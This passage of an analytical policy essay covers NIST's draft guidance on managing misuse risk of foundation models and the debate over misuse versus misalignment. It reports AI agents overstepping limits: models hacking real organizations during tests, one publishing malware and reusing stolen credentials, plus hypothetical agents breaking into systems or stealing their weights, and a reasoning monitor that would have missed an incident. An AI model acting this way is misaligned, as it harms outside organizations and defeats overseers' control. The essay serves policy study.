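The tests suggest that, with safeguards in place, Heron would lead to two extra attacks a year, leaving a residual risk of $4 million. This is below the $5 million the company has decided to tolerate. But safeguards are often brittle, and attackers will keep learning after the release, so the company adds a $3 million margin of safety for what its tests may have missed. This brings the total to $7 million, which rules out a general release. The company instead offers Heron to vetted security firms first, which it estimates would cut the residual risk to $1 million, or $4 million with the margin.

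After the release, automated systems scan for misuse and people review the flagged cases. The company pays outsiders who report weaknesses and promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith. It publishes regular reports on its evaluations and safeguards, withholding details that would help attackers, and shares verified cases of misuse with other developers. The institute warned that even a company that did all this could not be sure of preventing misuse.

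### Objections and revisions

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Industry commenters often complained that developers did not yet know how to make the measurements the draft called for. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, made this complaint in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) and wanted NIST to label any practice that lacked technical guidance "aspirational". Although the guidance was voluntary, SIIA had reason to care about the label because legislators borrow from NIST's work, as they had in Colorado's AI law. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, wanted NIST to recommend research into the missing measurement methods.

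The institute partly accommodated them by adding an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk and a note acknowledging that current science may not allow developers to achieve every objective fully. But it made its description of each objective firmer, changing "an aspirational outcome" in July to "a target outcome" in January.

Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford drew a different lesson from the same weakness. Under the first draft, developers would set a risk threshold for each threat profile and release a model only if its estimated risk was tolerable. Schuett and colleagues considered such estimates too unreliable to decide a release. They preferred capability thresholds, which tie a level of ability to the safeguards it requires. For example, Heron's developer might commit to restricting access if the model can break into a realistic test network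 unaided. Evaluators can check that more reliably than they can estimate how many extra attacks on hospitals the model would lead to. Schuett and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

The second draft has no risk thresholds. Developers instead match dangerous abilities to safeguards, which is close to what Schuett and colleagues proposed. But the release decision still depends on the company's own tolerance for risk. In the Heron example, a tolerance of $8 million would have allowed the general release, and the guidance does not rule out that figure.

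Developers of open-weight models had a more specific complaint. The first draft recommended monitoring a model's use, restricting access after misuse and preventing theft, but a developer can do little of this after publishing the weights. The AI Alliance objected that such advice conflicted with the nature of open models and would draw developers into other companies' business. A research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center (2024) was disappointed that open-source AI seemed to be an "afterthought". Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* described the draft as focused on closed models from big technology companies.

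The institute had made some allowance for open models, for example by suggesting that developers who cannot restrict access learn from misuse when planning later releases. A developer's inability to withdraw a model is also a reason for more care before release, as well as for different advice afterward. Schuett and colleagues wanted stricter treatment for open developers, and recommended more extensive risk assessments and no open release of a model more capable than all existing ones.

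In its January draft, the institute made protection against theft an objective only "if necessary". It suggested that developers offer a model through their own service before publishing its weights, and work with hosting platforms against versions altered for misuse. A new section gives roles to others in the supply chain, including cloud providers, app developers and users, as both industry and civil society groups had asked. The institute also softened some of its advice. In July it had advised developers that could not manage the risk to consider modifying, delaying or canceling a release, but in January it dropped canceling. The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

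One of those was to use marginal risk. The first draft already had developers compare a model with an attacker's other tools, without using the term. In January the institute made marginal risk the explicit subject of the guidance, which leaves the guidance open to the moving baseline problem.

Civil liberties groups thought the scope was too narrow. The first draft explicitly excluded bias and discrimination, but the Center for Democracy & Technology and the research institute Data & Society pointed out in their *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that people can use a model to discriminate on purpose. This objection to the definition is sound, since such use is deliberate and harmful. The two groups also argued that safeguards can harm the people they are supposed to protect. For instance, automated data filters often remove a disproportionate number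 of images of LGBTQ+ people.

The institute removed the explicit mention of bias and discrimination but still left them out of scope. In its response to the second draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, CDT accepted that one document could not cover everything and called the revision "a marked improvement". It turned instead to privacy. Because people type highly sensitive things into chatbots, CDT wanted developers to look for misuse with methods that show them only anonymized, aggregated data. That would protect users, but a developer may need to see an individual conversation to stop a particular attacker.

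The second draft also added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. In its comments, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group, praised the draft's biological material but found that it gave developers no way to know which safeguards work. The center suggested that uplift studies include additional groups using versions of the model with different safeguards.

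The center also worried that the guidance could lead to dangerous experiments. If a red team gets alarming instructions out of a model, the model's developer may feel pressure to test them in a laboratory. The center wanted NIST to recommend against tests that come close to making dangerous, transmissible agents. It also asked NIST to say more about accidents, such as a model giving a well-meaning researcher a procedure for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. The biological appendix briefly mentions unintentional harm, even though the main guidance excludes it. The center also wanted the guidance to apply to large AI models built specifically for biology, which it considers the most likely source of new and more dangerous pathogens.

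### What became of the guidance

NIST released the second draft on January 15, 2025. Five days later President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. The guidance had other legal bases, including the National AI Initiative Act, and NIST kept the comment period open until March 15. But the agency appears never to have issued a final version, so the requests from CDT and Johns Hopkins went unanswered.

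In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced CAISI's draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models, which is one part of the measurement objective in NIST AI 800-1, and it is not a successor to that document. NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, is also about measurement. Developers therefore have newer federal advice on testing a model, but the only federal advice on using test results to decide whether to release it is still the unfinished 2025 draft of NIST AI 800-1.

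In 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. The new order expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models, but does not require a license or government clearance.

CAISI changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI, and US government documents have used it in place of "AI" since autumn 2026. The term does not imply that a system is smarter than people.

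In November 2026, the Associated Press described the US center for AI safety as being in difficulty (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would politicize the center's work and that it might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

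The center had no permanent leader either. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. NIST was still publishing work on methods, and its draft on uplift studies came out about two weeks after the AP story. But without the test results, outsiders have less evidence for checking developers' safety claims.

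## Misuse or misalignment: where the line falls and which deserves more attention

NIST limited its guidance in AI 800-1 to deliberate misuse, so anyone who applies it has to distinguish misuse from misalignment. The usual test is whether the harm came from a person's intention or from the AI system's own aims.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version of the test. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.) It sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the defenses differ. In misuse the adversary is the user, so the developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of that person's reach. In misalignment the adversary is the AI system, so the developer tries to train it better and, in case that fails, monitors it as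 a company would monitor an employee it doesn't trust. The paper classifies harm that a system causes unknowingly as a "mistake". It also keeps the structural category from the 2019 taxonomy, whose co-author Allan Dafoe also worked on this paper.

### Four cases

Suppose a criminal directs an AI agent, a system that can take actions on a computer by itself, through each step of breaking into a company's network. This is misuse because the aim is the criminal's, even if the agent does nearly all the work. A more obedient agent would do more damage.

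Suppose an accountant asks an agent to collect last year's invoices. The agent has no password for one supplier's system, so it breaks in and downloads them. This isn't misuse, because the accountant meant no harm. It is harder to say whether it is misalignment, because the agent was pursuing the accountant's own goal by means she would have forbidden. For Shah and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the system caused the harm "knowingly". They use the word broadly enough to cover a learned bias that works like an instinct, and even a system that has learned in training to believe a harmful act is good. But there is still no reliable method for determining what the agent knew.

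A developer might also discover in testing that its model is very useful for cyberattacks, and release it anyway to keep up with a rival. If a gang then uses the model to attack a hospital, the gang has misused it. The developer's part is harder to classify, because it did not want the attack and the model did what its user asked. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so neither category fits a reckless developer well. Structural risk doesn't fit well either, because this one developer might have prevented the attack by withholding the model.

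Finally, the leader of a company or a state might order an obedient AI system to help seize power. This is an extreme case of misuse, because someone intends the harm. DeepMind's wording fits it badly, however, because the developer may be giving the order. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats this danger as a separate category. He compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a datacenter. The country might have hostile aims, a possibility he calls "autonomy risks". His two kinds of misuse assume instead that it follows instructions. Terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use it to dominate the world.

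Some scenarios involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe, for example, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They recommend using defenses against both in such cases.

### Negligence and known side effects

The reckless developer is central to the AI researcher David Krueger's main complaint, which is about treating accident and misuse as the only options. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, was writing about existential risks ("x-risks"), such as human extinction. He thinks most of this risk is structural, as with climate change, and expects companies to deploy AI negligently unless regulation makes them account for the harm to others. He argues that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, and in some cases did, while calling it misuse suggests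 a supervillain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Neither word fits a side effect that someone foresaw and accepted.

Rohin Shah, the lead author of the later DeepMind paper, replied in the comments on Krueger's post that people readily blame someone for an accident, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still considered "structural" the better description in many cases. He worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives to be less careful.

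Shah is right that calling something an "accident" doesn't rule out blame. As another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out, a US presidential commission investigated the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and assigned plenty of blame. But Krueger's point about incentives doesn't depend on the word, because a company that has been blamed will still fear losing to a less careful rival.

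Byrnes and Rob Bensinger defended the simpler test of whether the developers intended what the AI did. If a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, Bensinger would count the outcome as unintended, because what the dictator wanted made no difference to it. Byrnes conceded that some disasters are neither accidents nor misuse. For example, two countries might each tell an AI system to win a war, and the systems might kill everyone in the process. Each system would have done what its makers asked, but nobody would have wanted the result.

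Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already described a disaster that seems to need both. Bob can buy an AI system that will make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but that is too far off to stop him. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. The systems' own values prevail, but only because people like Bob knowingly chose them. Grace concludes that the outcome required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment, and she considers this a natural way for an economy to go wrong.

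Bob falls into both categories, unlike Krueger's negligent developer, who falls between them. Calling Bob a misuser stretches the term, since he accepts the harm without aiming at it. His choice also matters little by itself, because his competitors would buy the system anyway, which makes the risk partly structural. Grace's example is most useful for thinking about prevention. Better-aligned systems would have avoided the outcome, and a law that stopped Bob and his competitors from buying dangerous systems might have avoided it too. Assigning the disaster to a single category could lead people to overlook one of these remedies.

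### The case for putting misuse first

People with bad intentions already exist, and motives like a fraudster's need no theory to explain them. David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at a nonproliferation group, makes this case in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (September 2026). He complains that debates about AI and biology often consist of competing assumptions. He writes that this "is not a story about AI systems running amok", and points to evidence that people are trying to misuse the technology now.

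The weakness of this premise is that most criminals want money, most spies want secrets, and very few people want mass death. The number of people with bad intentions is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. But if a model can give one person the abilities of a large organization, a few people who want mass death may be enough to cause it.

The misuse side can also cite documented incidents. Stiefel was responding to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also stole a drone maker's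 proprietary software and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. People chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, and the agents did much of the remaining work.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a mostly automated cyberattack, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding lone criminals as well as states working the same way.

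These cases show that serious misuse happens, but not how often. Anthropic selected the most notable ones it had found, and it can't report the ones it missed. Almost none involved its strongest models, so the cases may also understate what attackers will be able to do. A record of past incidents gives little information about harms that would be unacceptable even once. Shah and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because developers must prepare for the worst harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them.

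The third premise is that worrying about misuse, unlike the traditional argument for catastrophic misalignment, requires no contested claim about the goals AI systems will have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain in *Misalignment or misuse?* that, on the traditional argument, power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system whose goals differ from ours would have a reason to take control from people. Critics object that a moderate amount of power may serve a goal about as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to take over has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system far more capable than people might find it easy to take over. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive evidence.

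Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also led the 2024 work on marginal risk, are more skeptical in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty was in their measurements, and better ones resolved it.

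Amodei offers the best answer to this premise. He agrees that the traditional argument treats a vague idea about incentives as proof, and he doesn't think misalignment is inevitable. But he points out that training already produces behavior that developers didn't want, such as deception and blackmail. Some of that behavior will be persistent and destructive, and it will become more dangerous as models become more capable. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of what AI systems ultimately want, but it also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

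### The case for putting misalignment first

Many safeguards against misuse depend on alignment, because they work only if the model behaves as its developer intended. For example, a model refuses to help a poisoner because of its training, so if the training went wrong, the refusal may fail too.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that trained refusals are brittle, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that the main defenses belong "downstream", where the attack takes place, and not in the model. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a phisher, because only the attacker knows the rest of the plan. Email filters are one downstream defense. Against biological weapons, suppliers can screen orders for dangerous materials. Such defenses work however the model behaves, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to help against misaligned systems as well.

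This is a good reply where the defenses exist. In a 2026 follow-up, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and will be at real risk, and they want governments to invest in protecting them. Until that happens, it matters whether a model's refusal holds, because it may be the only thing stopping an unskilled attacker from harming a hospital.

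Another premise is that having honest users doesn't protect against misalignment. If a developer could limit access to honest people, it would prevent nearly all misuse, but the accountant's agent would still break into the supplier's system. Narayanan and Kapoor object that organizations don't give important work to systems that have failed at less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

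That protection depends on people adopting AI gradually and on systems behaving later as they did in tests. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Some models have also behaved deceptively in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem and expect better AI to also help detect it.

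The last premise is that measures against misuse may concentrate power. If only governments and a few approved companies can use the strongest models, nobody else can check how they use them. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that serious restrictions would require continuing government authority over which models people may release. They expect little benefit, because open-weight models are only months behind the strongest models.

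But measures against misalignment can concentrate power too. Narayanan and Kapoor make this criticism of plans to contain superintelligent AI, which they think would need central control of the technology. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that progress on alignment itself makes a catastrophic misuse more feasible, because a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably obeys. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly have this effect, though in principle researchers could find techniques that don't. The concern about power is therefore a reason to limit what any small group can do with AI, but not a reason to prioritize either misuse or misalignment.

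### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. In these tests, a model had to hack a fictional target and find a secret on it. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, in which the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated.

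In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and changed its explanation. It now attributed the models' behavior to misalignment, specifically recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

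The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped once it realized that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. The incidents therefore give little support to the traditional argument about systems that seek power, but they fit Amodei's argument well. They also support the premise about good users, because the people running the tests did not want to harm any real organization. This support is limited because the evaluators had told the models to hack something and had turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Proper isolation from the internet would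 probably have prevented all four incidents, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on outside defenses.

However, isolation is not always available. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

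The findings give more reason to doubt that testing will catch misaligned systems early. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of one such exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as having no real stakes. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack, so the premise that safeguards depend on alignment holds for only some of them.

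The Russian campaign did more damage than these incidents, and the damage was deliberate. Judged by the harm documented in 2026, misuse deserves more attention. But misalignment has now harmed outsiders too, and a developer that had prepared only for malicious users would have been unprepared for the Mythos 5 incident. In practice, the two priorities also compete less than the debate implies, since DeepMind's plans for both risks include monitoring and limits on access.

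### Instructed and uninstructed actions

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's stated or implicit limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in material it reads, the agencies count the action as instructed.

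Under this test, investigators can look for an instruction, which they can often find in the records, and don't have to determine what the agent knew or wanted. The accountant's agent caused a control incident, but the criminal's did not. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, but an event can be both, as the break-in at the supplier was.

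Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify under the definition, because the evaluators had told the models to attack a target and had not specified which systems were off limits. The attacks on outsiders still appear to meet the definition, since it covers implicit limits and the evaluators had said there was no internet access. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to state the limits of a task clearly, restrict agents' network access, expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors, and notify the government after an incident.

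The definition does not cover reckless developers, because it applies only to the actions of AI agents. It also does not cover leaders who use AI to seize power, because an agent that helps them is following its operator's instructions.
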